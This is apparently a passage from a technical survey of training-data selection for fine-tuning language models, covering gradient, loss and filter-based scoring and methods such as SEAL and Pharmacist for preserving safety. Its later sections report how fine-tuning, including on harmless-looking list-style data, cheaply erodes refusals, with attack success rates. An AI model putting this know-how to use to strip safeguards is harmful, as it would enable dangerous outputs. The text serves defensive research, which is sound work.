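where $G(m, \theta)$ is the training loss on the subset and $|m|$ is its size. This charges the model for a training loss either above or below the expected level. The approximation is cheap but loose. Two subsets of the same size get the same expected loss even if one is much harder to learn. Many different models can also have the right loss. If the expected loss for A alone is 0.02, both $t = 0.8$ and $t = 1.2$ satisfy the penalty, and the method will favour 0.8 because it is closer to the target, even if training would produce 1.2.

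A small experiment on 1,000 handwritten digits shows how much accuracy the approximation loses. Training fully on every sampled subset gave an average accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 92.3% for CADS, 91.9% for Zhou and colleagues' method and 89.8% for random subsets.

The best selection changed with the budget. In a test on CIFAR-10 images from five sources with different amounts of label noise, CADS used almost only the clean source when the budget was small. With a larger budget, it added the source with 22.5% wrong labels, because new images with some wrong labels had become more useful than repeats of the clean ones. This selection reached 67.2% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for the clean source alone and 57.0% for all the data.

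Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern when fine-tuning GPT-2 on 1,000 responses from GPT-4 and 9,000 from a weaker model. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

| Examples used in training, counting repeats | Best single source | All data | CADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.01 | 8.26 | 8.01 |
| 20,000 | 8.02 | 8.01 | 7.92 |
| 30,000 | 8.21 | 7.90 | 7.85 |
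| 50,000 | 8.87 | 7.77 | 7.77 |

CADS matched the better of the two simple choices at the smallest and largest budgets and improved on it by about 1% in between. Its advantage was clearer with 13 sources, where its perplexity was between 6.90 and 6.97, compared with 7.39 to 7.90 for sampling equally from each source. Wan and colleagues estimate that a selection used only once takes five to seven times as much compute as one ordinary training run. With two sources, a developer could try both simple choices in two runs.

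## Cheaper scores from gradients, losses and simple filters

Learning data weights usually takes at least one extra training run, and often several. Many developers instead score each example in the pool once and fine-tune on the top scorers. Several popular scores are rough solutions to the two-level problem, including some that were not derived from it. Other filters use only an example's words, length or apparent quality, with no information from training.

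### One training step instead of many

Take a model with parameters $\theta$ and replace the inner training with a single gradient step on a subset $S$ of the pool:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

If the step is small, the fall in the target loss is roughly the slope of that loss times the distance moved:

$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta) - L_{\text{target}}(\theta') \approx \eta \sum_{i \in S} \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

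Each example adds the same term to the sum regardless of what else the subset contains. The best subset of $k$ examples is therefore the $k$ with the largest dot products, so we can find it by sorting the examples instead of searching over a huge number of subsets. Ren and colleagues used the same dot product to weight the examples within a batch, while here we use it to rank the whole pool.

In the two-example problem at $t = 0$, A scores 0.6 and B scores −0.6. Keeping the top example gives A alone, which is the best hard selection, but the better weighting of 0.8 can't be found from the scores. Every extra copy of A would also score 0.6, although a model trained on A alone already overshoots the target. The scores also depend on the value of $t$ at which the developer computes them. At $t = 1$, where training on A ends, A scores zero and B scores 0.8.

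Influence functions apply the same idea at the end of training. They estimate how the target loss of a trained model would change if one example had counted slightly more. Frank Hampel introduced them in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The formula is the same as for the implicit gradient, including the inverse Hessian. As *BLADE* points out, an influence function is the outer gradient computed when all the data weights are equal. A bi-level method changes the weights a little, updates the model and computes the gradient again. In the two-example problem, it stops at a weight of 0.8, where the gradient is zero. A ranking by influence uses only the first gradient, so even when it gives the right direction for changing a weight, it may not show how far to change it.

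### How LESS scores a pool

LESS is the best-known method of this kind for fine-tuning. Princeton University's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* (2024) describes its setting as having a few handwritten examples of a type of query and looking for the most relevant data in a large pool. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples and target sets of between 9 and 285. They avoided influence functions, which are expensive for language models and which some studies had found unreliable, and built on the one-step dot product. The procedure is as follows:

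1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, and save a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each pass.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the LoRA gradient of every example in the pool and convert it into the step that Adam would take.
3. Compress each of these steps to 8,192 numbers and store them.
4. Compute and compress the gradients of the target examples, and average them within each subtask, such as one language or one school subject.
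5. Measure how closely each pool example's step lines up with each subtask's gradient, and add up the results over the four checkpoints.
6. Give each example its highest score on any subtask, and fine-tune the final model on the top 5%.

Ideally, the method would use the gradients the model will have during the final training, but these depend on which data the method selects. The warm-up in the first step, a short run on random data, provides approximate gradients and the running averages that Adam needs. When Xia and colleagues skipped the warm-up and took gradients from the original Llama-2-7B, the average result on three benchmarks fell from 49.3 to 46.2, barely above the result for randomly chosen data. Some of that drop may have come from using plain gradients, which they had to do because they had no Adam averages without the warm-up.

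Adam shrinks the steps of parameters whose gradients are usually large, so the conversion for Adam can change whether an example looks helpful or harmful. The curvature correction in the implicit gradient can have the same effect.

The compression is a random projection. Each of the 8,192 new numbers is the sum of all the entries in the gradient, with a random plus or minus sign on each entry. This roughly preserves dot products, with a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.011, for two vectors of length one. A LoRA gradient for Llama-2-7B can have more than 100 million entries, so the projection can shrink it by a factor of more than 12,000. All the compressed steps together take 17.7 gigabytes.

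In the fifth step, LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. An example's loss is an average over its tokens, and in long responses the tokens' gradients partly cancel, which leaves a small gradient. Plain dot products therefore favoured short responses, and models trained on the examples selected this way did markedly worse. But scaling the gradients also discards useful information about their size. In the two-example problem, a third example that pulled $t$ towards 10 would have the same cosine as A, although its dot product would be ten times as large and training on it would be disastrous. With cosine similarity, the score ranks examples by the direction of their gradients and no longer estimates how much the target loss would fall.

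Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 processor, and the ranking took less than a minute. The gradient stage needs a forward and a backward pass for every example at four checkpoints, which is about as much arithmetic as training on the full pool four times. A developer using LESS can therefore save computation only by reusing the stored gradients for several targets or by scoring the data with a smaller model. Xia and colleagues found that examples chosen with Llama-2-7B also suited a 13-billion-parameter Llama and a Mistral model, and that a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters could choose useful data for much larger models.

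Gradients can identify training examples that share the target's task but not its language. In one case, the target was a Bengali question with a passage containing the answer. Two methods, one based on word overlap and the other on the model's internal representations, selected Bengali texts for unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. The top choice of LESS, which uses gradients, was in English, but it was also a question to answer from a passage.

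In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores predict the target loss. They sorted a pool into ten bands by distance from the target examples and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band. With LESS gradients, the target loss rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. With two kinds of text embedding (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), the pattern was weak or inconsistent. The one-step approximation therefore seems good enough to order groups of examples by target loss, though a lower loss did not always improve test results.

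### Allowing for the other examples

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not account for how examples combine. If the pool contains a high-scoring example twice, both copies get the same score, as though the second would help as much as the first. Selecting the top examples from a single ranked list can make this worse, because many of them may resemble the same few target examples and none may resemble the rest. Nayak and colleagues describe a round-robin alternative that goes through the target examples in turn and selects the closest remaining candidate for each. This spreads the selection over the target set but still allows near-duplicates.

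A more direct remedy is to keep the next term in the expansion of the target loss. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, describes a relative of LESS whose score includes the Hessian of the validation loss. DualSFT, the method that Chen, Yang and Wu proposed for balancing a new task against existing abilities, also uses second-order terms. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ and $H$ is now the Hessian of the target loss, the fall in that loss after one step on $S$ is approximately

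$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} \nabla L_{\text{target}} \cdot g_i \; - \; \frac{\eta^2}{2} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in S} g_i^{\top} H g_j.$$

The double sum contains a term for every pair of examples. Two examples that push the model the same way along a curved direction share a penalty, because together they may overshoot. Finding the best subset under this formula is again a hard search, so DualSFT averages the pair terms into a single score per example:

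$$s_i = \Big( \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{target}} - \frac{\eta^2}{2} \, c \odot G \Big) \cdot g_i.$$

Here $G$ is the sum of all the gradients in the pool, $c$ estimates each parameter's curvature from Adam's averages, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The score is a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that equals the average gain from adding the example, over all possible orders of adding the pool's examples.

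The average can be negative for an example worth keeping, as in a pool of four copies of A and one B. Training fully on this pool gives $t = 0.6$ and a target loss of zero. In a single step from $t = 0$ with $\eta = 0.2$, each A moves $t$ up by 0.2 and B moves it down by 0.2. If B is added last, it brings $t$ from 0.8 back to 0.6 and lowers the target loss by 0.02. If B is added first, it raises the loss by 0.14. Over all five positions, B's average gain is −0.06, while each A has a score of 0.06. Dropping B because of its negative score would raise the target loss after full training from zero to 0.08. The second-order score includes the interactions between examples, but a ranking still cannot show that B is useful only alongside several As.

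DualSFT takes less compute than LESS, since it needs only one checkpoint from a short warm-up and two passes over the pool. The developer can also use the same gradients to score the model's parameters and choose which to train. In the main ablation, Chen, Yang and Wu fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on coding data, using 10% of the examples and training 5% of the parameters. Removing the second-order term lowered the average score for coding and general ability from 47.12 to 44.11.

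That effect is surprisingly large. The method sets $\eta$ to the learning rate divided by the number of examples. If the average pool gradient and the target gradient are similar in size, the ratio of the correction to the first-order term is about $c/2$ times the learning rate. Learning rates for full fine-tuning are typically around 0.00001, and $c$ is a typical gradient size, usually far below 1, so the correction should hardly change the ranking. In a separate test that selected only parameters, removing the term lowered performance by 0.64 points, which is more consistent with a minor refinement.

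### Matching gradients without a target set

Other methods choose a subset as a whole by looking for a coreset, a small weighted set of examples whose total gradient is close to that of the entire pool. If eight examples fall into groups of three, three and two, with identical gradients within each group, then one example from each group, weighted 3, 3 and 2, has the same effect as all eight. The weights mean that duplicates are handled properly. In the pool of four As and one B, a coreset would keep one A with weight 4 and one B with weight 1, which trains the model to the right answer.

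Gradient matching gets the right answer in that example only because the pool already had the right mix. From a pool with equal numbers of A and B, it would reproduce the equal mix and leave a target loss of 0.18. The method removes redundancy and assumes that the pool as a whole is worth imitating.

*BRIEF* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient matching to instruction tuning. It splits the loss of each response into two parts. The knowledge part is the loss when the model predicts the response without seeing the prompt, and the instruction part is the change in loss when the prompt is added. For example, a response with an average loss of 2.0 without the prompt and 1.5 with it has a knowledge part of 2.0 and an instruction part of −0.5. A subset can match the total gradient without matching the gradient of either part, because the two errors may cancel. BRIEF therefore limits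 the error in each part separately. It repeatedly adds the example that most improves the subset's coverage of the pool, then weights each chosen example by how many others it represents.

The researchers call the method bi-level, but neither level trains a model. The outer problem is to divide an allowance for error between the two parts of the loss, and the inner problem is to choose the subset for that division. The selection doesn't use a target loss.

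In the largest test, BRIEF selected 5% of a pool of about 900,000 examples for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The model averaged 42.09 over nine benchmarks, compared with 42.88 when trained on the whole pool. Selection and training together took about a quarter as much computation as training on the whole pool, and selection accounted for more than four-fifths of that. The number of comparisons between examples also grows with the square of the pool size, so the method becomes harder to use on very large pools, where it would save the most computation.

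*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOOM, which works within each training batch and corrects a flaw in ordinary gradient matching. When a method compares each example's gradient with the batch average, that average includes the example itself, so a large, erratic gradient matches partly because it is being compared with itself. Suppose three sound examples have the gradient (1, 0) and a corrupted one has (0, 3). The batch average is (0.75, 0.75). The dot product with this average is 0.75 for each sound example and 2.25 for the corrupted one, so the method ranks the corrupted example highest.

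LOOM compares each example with the average of the others in the batch, instead of with a target set. The sound examples then score 0.67 and the corrupted one scores zero. LOOM uses these scores to build a weighted subset, allowing for overlap between examples, and takes an ordinary Adam step on that subset.

Training on half a batch can be better than training on all of it if some gradients are much noisier than others. Suppose the gradient noise has variance 1 for half the examples and $v$ for the rest. In a batch of 128, averaging only the cleaner half gives a variance of 1/64, while averaging everything gives $(1+v)/256$, so dropping the noisier half lowers the variance when $v$ exceeds 3. Chen, Luo and colleagues derive a general form of this condition and find that batches in real fine-tuning usually meet it.

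In the main experiment, LOOM chose 64 of every 128 examples. Average accuracy on four tasks rose from 54.2% to 56.5% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and each step took about 5% longer. With 20% of the responses replaced by answers to other prompts, only 3.6% of the examples LOOM selected were corrupted. When each example was compared with an average that included that example, and everything else stayed the same, average accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

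Agreement with the rest of the batch detects random errors well but systematic errors poorly. If most of a pool gives confident but unsafe advice, the unsafe examples will agree with each other. If a batch contained equal numbers of A and B, LOOM would have no basis for favouring either. Chen, Luo and colleagues note that a target set provides extra information when the intended task differs from the pool. On a multilingual question-answering test of that kind, LOOM did worse than GREATS, an earlier method that scores each batch against a few target examples. The researchers also warn that LOOM may reduce the influence of legitimate but rare material, such as minority dialects.

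### Excess loss and a moving reference model

Losses take less compute than gradients because they need no backward pass. The loss of the model being trained is a poor score by itself, since a high loss may mean that an example is new and useful or that it is impossible to predict. Excess loss separates these cases by subtracting the loss of a reference model trained on trusted data. Sören Mindermann and colleagues used it to choose whole examples in 2022, and Zhenghao Lin and colleagues applied it to tokens in 2024 with RHO-1. The numbers in this table are invented to show the idea.

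| Token | Loss of model in training | Loss of reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common word | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A digit in a random serial number | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| A step in a maths solution | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Ranking by loss alone would put the serial number first. Excess loss selects the maths instead, because the reference model's low loss on it shows that it can be learned. RHO-1 trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss.

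This score also approximates the outer gradient. Suppose the reference model is the current model after one small step of size $\eta$ on the target set. The excess loss of example $i$ is then

$$\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{target}}\big) \approx \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{target}} \cdot \nabla \ell_i,$$

which is the one-step dot product again. In the two-example problem at $t = 0$, a step of size 0.1 moves the reference to 0.06. The excess loss is 0.058 for A and −0.062 for B, close to the expected 0.06 and −0.06.

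The approximation requires a reference model close to the one being trained, but RHO-1 trains its reference model beforehand and never updates it. As the main model improves, its excess loss over the reference shrinks towards zero or becomes negative on more and more tokens, so the ranking carries less information about what the model still has to learn.

*BLADE* derives a moving reference model from the penalty method, which adjusts each data weight according to the difference between the losses of two copies of the model. This difference is a negative excess loss, with the copy that has also trained on the target set as the reference. The bi-level problem therefore determines how to train the reference, whereas earlier excess-loss methods chose this by intuition.

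In BLADE's main experiments, the reference restarts every 1,000 steps as a copy of the current model. It trains briefly on the target set and the selected training data, then stays fixed while the program uses it to score the tokens for the next 1,000 steps. In each batch, the main model trains on the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss. The restart serves the same purpose as the one in BOOST. Because the reference losses are computed in advance, the processors only have to hold one copy in memory at a time.

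The researchers tested BLADE by continuing to pre-train existing models on five billion tokens of mathematical web text. The target set came from two collections of maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests.

| Model | All tokens | RHO-1 | BLADE | Time for RHO-1 | Time for BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 16.7% | 25.7% | 29.7% | 432 minutes | 494 minutes |
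| Llama2-7B | 33.8% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 2,141 minutes | 2,375 minutes |
| Llama2-13B | 43.7% | 52.5% | 54.4% | 3,635 minutes | 4,531 minutes |

The fixed reference already gave most of the gain over ordinary training. The moving reference added two to four points and took 11% to 25% longer. The RHO-1 results come from the BLADE team's own implementation, which lacked part of the original reference data because its owners had not released it. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained directly on the target problems, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires selection.

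On a broader mix of text with general benchmarks, the lead over RHO-1 was smaller, at 51.9% against 50.7%. Varying the restart interval between 500 and 2,000 steps made little difference. The convergence proof covers a version that ranks the whole pool at every update, and the researchers leave a proof for the batch version they ran to future work.

None of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. A fine-tuning run may last only a few hundred or a few thousand steps, so a fixed reference has less time to become outdated. *BLADE* mentions one related fine-tuning method, Token Cleaning. It also updates its reference, but it cleans the data before training a new model on what remains.

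### Filters that ignore training

The filters that need the least compute use no gradients or specially trained reference model. Each relies on an assumption about what good data looks like.

| Filter | Assumption | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | Useful examples share vocabulary with the target set | Counting words, with no model |
| Embeddings | Useful examples resemble the target set in meaning | One forward pass per example |
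| Quality ratings | The rating model can recognise a good response | One query to a strong model per example |
| Perplexity or difficulty | How hard a response is to predict shows its value | One or two forward passes per example |
| Length | Longer responses teach more | Almost none |
| Diversity | Near-duplicates add little | Embeddings and comparisons between examples |
| Random choice | The pool is good enough on average | None |

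DSIR, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the main method based on word statistics. It counts words and short phrases in the target set and in the pool, then weights each candidate by how much more typical its wording is of the target set than of the pool. If "dosage" is four times as common in the target set as in the pool, each use of the word multiplies a candidate's weight by four. DSIR then samples examples in proportion to their weights, which preserves more variety than keeping only the top-ranked ones. But a correct medical answer and a dangerous one can use almost the same words, so DSIR can find the right topic without distinguishing good advice from bad.

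Embeddings can match paraphrases that share few words, but they have a similar limitation, since two answers may be close in overall meaning and differ on the one point that matters. If the same model computes both, an embedding takes roughly a third of the computation of a gradient at a single checkpoint, because a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. A small embedding model needs much less.

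A strong language model can rate the quality of each example. This can catch mistakes that word counts miss, and it needs no target examples. But the ratings depend on the rater's instructions and preferences, and they don't account for what the model being trained has already learned. A pool of 270,000 examples also needs 270,000 ratings, though a developer can reuse them for other models.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues note that filters based on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, tend to favour simple, repetitive sentences. The instruction-following difficulty score instead divides the perplexity of a response with its prompt by the perplexity without it. For the response with a loss of 1.5 with its prompt and 2.0 without it, the ratio is $e^{1.5-2.0}$, or 0.61. A ratio near 1 means that the prompt hardly helps the model predict the response, and the filter keeps such examples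 because it treats them as difficult and worth learning. But a response that belongs to a different prompt also has a ratio near 1, so the score can fail to distinguish difficult examples from incorrect ones.

Length is easy to measure, but a filter that prefers long responses may only teach the model to write more. Diversity filters group similar examples and keep a few from each group, which saves training time when the pool contains many copies or paraphrases. They can also select more bad data, because errors and oddities are often unlike the rest of the pool, so developers often combine diversity with a measure of quality.

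A random sample has roughly the same mix of topics and share of bad examples as the pool. Random selection becomes harder to beat as the developer keeps more of the data, and if the developer keeps the whole pool, every method selects the same examples. Under simplifying assumptions, Nayak and colleagues prove an upper limit on the advantage of careful selection, and part of that limit shrinks as the selected set grows.

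## Selecting data that keeps a model safe during fine-tuning

Filters based on vocabulary, length or general quality can miss examples that look harmless but make a model more likely to answer dangerous requests. A developer can find such examples with bi-level selection, by using safe responses as the target set and lowering the weight of any data that makes the model worse at producing them. SEAL, the best-known method of this kind, did well in its developers' tests but less well in other groups' tests, and some simpler methods have matched it.

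### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and similar harms. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can undo this training. Five passes through ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, broke the safeguards of a GPT model available through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content also weakened refusals, but to a lesser extent.

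Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned three models on harmless tasks: writing database queries, solving school maths problems and summarising chats. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of these requests that the model failed to refuse.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After database queries | After maths | After chat summaries |
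|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 18.5 | 7.6 | 30.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 34.5 | 29.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 27.0 | 14.5 | 33.9 |

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on database queries raised the rate from 0 to 12.4%. Mixing 100 harmful examples into any of the three datasets raised it above 93% for every model in the table.

Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety far more than others. In 2024 Luxi He and colleagues searched ordinary instruction data for examples whose gradients or internal representations resembled those of harmful ones. After fine-tuning on just 100 of these, a Llama 2 chat model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on random examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists or maths questions.

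Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, found a similar pattern in Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset. Among the 1,000 examples that their method rated most damaging, between 52% and 87% had point-by-point answers, depending on the model, compared with 28% of the whole dataset. These examples' answers were also about two and a half times as long as average. Li and colleagues suggest that because refusals are usually short, training on long, structured answers disrupts the model's tendency to refuse. A list of cleaning tips and a list of steps for making a weapon may have similar gradients, since both train the model to begin a detailed answer immediately. A filter that checks only for harmful content would not remove the cleaning tips.

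### How SEAL ranks examples

Shen and colleagues designed SEAL, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, for developers who have a safe dataset and a larger or less trustworthy pool. One possible user is a company that fine-tunes its own model on data uploaded by customers. The method has four stages:

1. Start with a model that already refuses harmful requests.
2. Learn a weight for each example in the pool, using the loss on the safe set as the outer loss.
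3. Rank the pool by weight and keep the top share, such as 80%.
4. Return to the original model and fine-tune it on the examples kept, giving them equal weight.

The second stage uses the two-copy penalty method, which lowers an example's weight if learning the safe responses makes the model worse at reproducing that example. One of SEAL's lowest-ranked examples was a friendly reply to someone who wanted to train a dog to attack people. If the loss on this reply were 1.2 for the copy trained on the pool alone and 1.9 for the copy that also learned from the safe set, the gap of 0.7 would lower the reply's weight.

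The main experiments used the one-copy shortcut, which ranks examples by loss alone and so can penalise difficult but safe answers. During training, SEAL multiplies the loss on the safe set by $1-\gamma$ and the weighted loss on the pool by $\gamma$. For Llama-3-8B, $\gamma$ was 0 in the first pass through the data, 0.03 in the second and 0.06 in the third. If the data weights average 1, the safe set had at least 94% of the total weight throughout. The ranking should then be close to what a developer would get by fine-tuning on the safe set alone and sorting the pool by the resulting model's loss. Shen and colleagues did not compare SEAL with this simpler filter, so their experiments do not show how much the bi-level method adds to it.

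### The original results and their cost

For the main test, Shen and colleagues built a pool called RedOrca from 90,000 examples in SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The safe set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca. Each selection method kept 80% of the pool.

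GPT-4 compared each fine-tuned model's responses with those of a model trained on the whole pool. A win rate above 50% means GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's responses more often. The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B and Merlinite-7B (based on Mistral) on HEx-PHI and on HH, a set of dialogues that tests helpfulness and harmlessness. SafeInstr adds a small number of safety examples to the pool and removes nothing.

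| Method | Llama, HEx-PHI | Llama, HH | Merlinite, HEx-PHI | Merlinite, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 56.3 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| DSIR | 54.0 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 62.3 |
| SafeInstr | 64.5 | 58.0 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| SEAL | 69.3 | 60.2 | 61.5 | 76.7 |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 77.3 | 67.2 | 64.9 | 76.4 |

If the test used all 330 HEx-PHI requests, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points. SEAL's 13-point lead over random selection on Llama is therefore too large to be due to chance, but its five-point lead over SafeInstr could be due to chance. On ordinary SlimOrca questions, SEAL scored 53.9% with Llama, close to SafeInstr's 54.2% and DSIR's 55.8%. With the smaller Pythia-2.8B model, SEAL led clearly on HH but scored slightly below random selection on HEx-PHI (54.5% against 55.5%).

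These win rates do not measure how often a model refuses. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the request is for help hacking into a company's database. Both models decline, but the reference model mentions that online tutorials exist, and the other model wins. A high win rate can therefore reflect better refusals as well as fewer harmful answers, and two models that both answer most harmful requests could still differ in win rate.

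The Merlinite results come from weights learned with a smaller model, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. The next table compares these weights with ones learned with Pythia-2.8B. The safety gain is the average number of points above 50% on HEx-PHI and HH, and the task gain is the same measure on SlimOrca. Times are for four A6000 processors.

| Data used to fine-tune Merlinite | Hours to learn weights | Hours to fine-tune | Safety gain | Task gain |
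|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| SEAL with Phi-3, top 80% | 20 | 13 | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| SEAL with Pythia, top 80% | 14 | 13 | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| Random 80% | 0 | 13 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| SEAL with Phi-3, top 20% | 20 | 3 | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| SEAL with Pythia, top 20% | 14 | 3 | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| Random 20% | 0 | 3 | 15.2 | 2.9 |

SEAL is more practical for large models because weights from a smaller model transfer to them. But selection and fine-tuning took 33 hours at best, about twice as long as training on all the data. Shen and colleagues note that a developer can reuse the ranking for later models trained on the same pool. That helps less in a fine-tuning service, where each customer brings a new dataset. *Antibody* (2026), which describes a rival defence that reweights examples during fine-tuning, criticises SEAL for needing a separately trained selector for each dataset and a cutoff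 chosen in advance.

SEAL helped much less when the pool contained no deliberately harmful data. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the top 90% of about 50,000 ordinary instruction examples, with a cleaned version of Alpaca as the safe set. The average win rate across three tests was 51.5% for SEAL and 50.8% for random selection, and random selection did slightly better on HEx-PHI (53.5% against 52.6%). The safe set may partly explain the small gain, because Li and colleagues later found many examples in Alpaca that weaken refusals.

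### Other explanations for SEAL's gains

Randomly selecting 20% of the pool matched SEAL's safety gain at that size, even though about a fifth of the random examples presumably came from the red-teaming data. Much of the gain at 20% must therefore come from something other than better data, most likely from less training. A model that takes a fifth as many steps stays closer to the original, which already refused harmful requests. SEAL's advantage is much clearer at 80%, where it led random selection by 11 to 14 points after the same amount of fine-tuning.

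The 80% cutoff also suits this pool unusually well. SlimOrca supplies 90,000 of the 112,000 examples, or 80.4%, so a perfect ranking would remove almost all the red-teaming data and hardly anything else. At a 90% cutoff, even a perfect ranking would leave about 10,800 red-teaming examples in the training data. A developer with an unfamiliar pool would not know where to cut. Shen and colleagues found that SEAL preserved safety at cutoffs from 20% to 80%, so choosing a low cutoff to be cautious can work, but it also discards more of the useful data.

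A more basic problem is that the safe set and the harmless part of the pool both come from SlimOrca, which contains mostly tidy questions and answers. The red-teaming data consists of conversations with a different assistant. Any method that ranks examples by their resemblance to SlimOrca would rank the red-teaming data low, even if it could not recognise harm. The outer loss measures performance on general instructions, with no particular emphasis on refusals. SEAL may have learned something about safety, but this experiment cannot show whether it did or only learned to recognise the source. A better test would use harmful and harmless examples written in the same style, and a safe set from a different source.

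The safe set had 112,000 examples, as many as the whole pool. A developer with that much safe data could simply fine-tune on it, so the test doesn't show how well SEAL works when trusted data are scarce.

### Tests of SEAL by other groups

Li and colleagues tested SEAL on data without planted harmful examples. They took 10,000 examples each of programming, medical and maths data, removed the 2,000 that each method ranked as most harmful to safety, and fine-tuned three models on the rest. GPT-4o then rated the models' answers to harmful requests on a five-point scale. On average, 23.0% of answers received the worst rating with SEAL and 22.8% with random selection. SEAL did better than random selection in five of the nine combinations of model and task, and worse in four.

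The test also included Li and colleagues' own method, LARF, which averaged 20.1%. Because they developed LARF, they had less reason to tune SEAL carefully. They attribute SEAL's weak results to its safe set, which again came from SlimOrca. They argue that this set, with more than 100,000 examples, inevitably contained some of the harmless-looking data that weakens refusals. If so, the outer loss would fall as the model fit the kind of data that SEAL is supposed to remove.

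*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* tested SEAL on answers to patients' questions. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 28% of the original answers as relatively safe. The researchers used the same model to rewrite 45,000 answers. Clinicians reviewed 25,000 of these for the safe set, and the other 20,000 went into the pool with 5,000 unrevised, high-risk answers. Each selection method kept 80% of the pool. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on PatientSafetyBench, a test of 466 questions. S-BDS is the researchers' variant of SEAL, with the entropy term that spreads the weights.

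| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 57.3 | 79.8 |
| Random 80% | 62.9 | 81.8 |
| DSIR | 62.7 | 81.3 |
| LESS | 63.1 | 82.0 |
| SEAL | 64.7 | 82.6 |
| S-BDS | 69.3 | 85.6 |

SEAL beat random selection by 1.8 points for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen. These leads amount to about eight and four questions, well within what chance could produce. S-BDS beat random selection by 6.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Qwen, and its lead for Llama is about twice the standard error.

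This test removes one of the problems with RedOrca, because all the questions come from the same medical website. But the harmless part of the pool and the safe set went through the same rewriting process, while the high-risk answers did not, so a method could succeed by recognising GPT-5.6 Sol's style. The 80% cutoff also equals the harmless share exactly, as before. Both make the test easier, so SEAL's small lead is weak support for the method.

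### Choosing the alignment data instead

A company that fine-tunes models for customers may not see their data in time to filter it. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, therefore select data for an earlier stage, when the developer first trains the model to refuse. The aim is to find refusal examples whose effects survive later harmful fine-tuning. The outer loss simulates that fine-tuning with a single harmful step:

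$$\min_w \; L_{\text{target}}\Big(\theta^*(w) - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{harm}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\theta^*(w)$ is the model trained on the weighted refusal data, $L_{\text{harm}}$ is its loss on harmful responses, and $\alpha$ is the size of the harmful step.

The two-example problem shows the effect if harmful data pulls $t$ towards −1. Without an attack, the best weight on A is 0.8, which puts $t$ at the target of 0.6. One harmful step with $\alpha = 0.2$ would then move it to 0.28. If the outer loss accounts for this step, the best weight on A is 1. Training then ends at $t = 1$, and the harmful step brings it back to 0.6. If no attack comes, $t$ stays at 1 and overshoots the target. The protection also fades during a long attack. After ten harmful steps, $t$ is −0.79, compared with −0.83 without the protection.

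Solving the full problem would require second derivatives, so Pharmacist replaces the inner training with one gradient step and treats the second-derivative term as a constant. An example gains weight if its gradient points the same way as the gradient of the target loss after the harmful step. The method needs 200 safe examples for the target set and 200 harmful ones for the simulated attack.

Liu and colleagues tested it by training Llama-2-7B on refusal data and then fine-tuning it on 1,000 maths examples, with between 0 and 30% of them replaced by harmful ones. They did this with each of two sources of refusal data, BeaverTails and RepNoise-Refusal. Each selection method kept a little under half of BeaverTails and about half of RepNoise-Refusal. TaskVary, an earlier method, picks the refusal examples least similar to the customer's data. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers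 to malicious requests, averaged over the five levels of harmful data.

| Refusal data | BeaverTails | RepNoise-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.1 | 25.9 |
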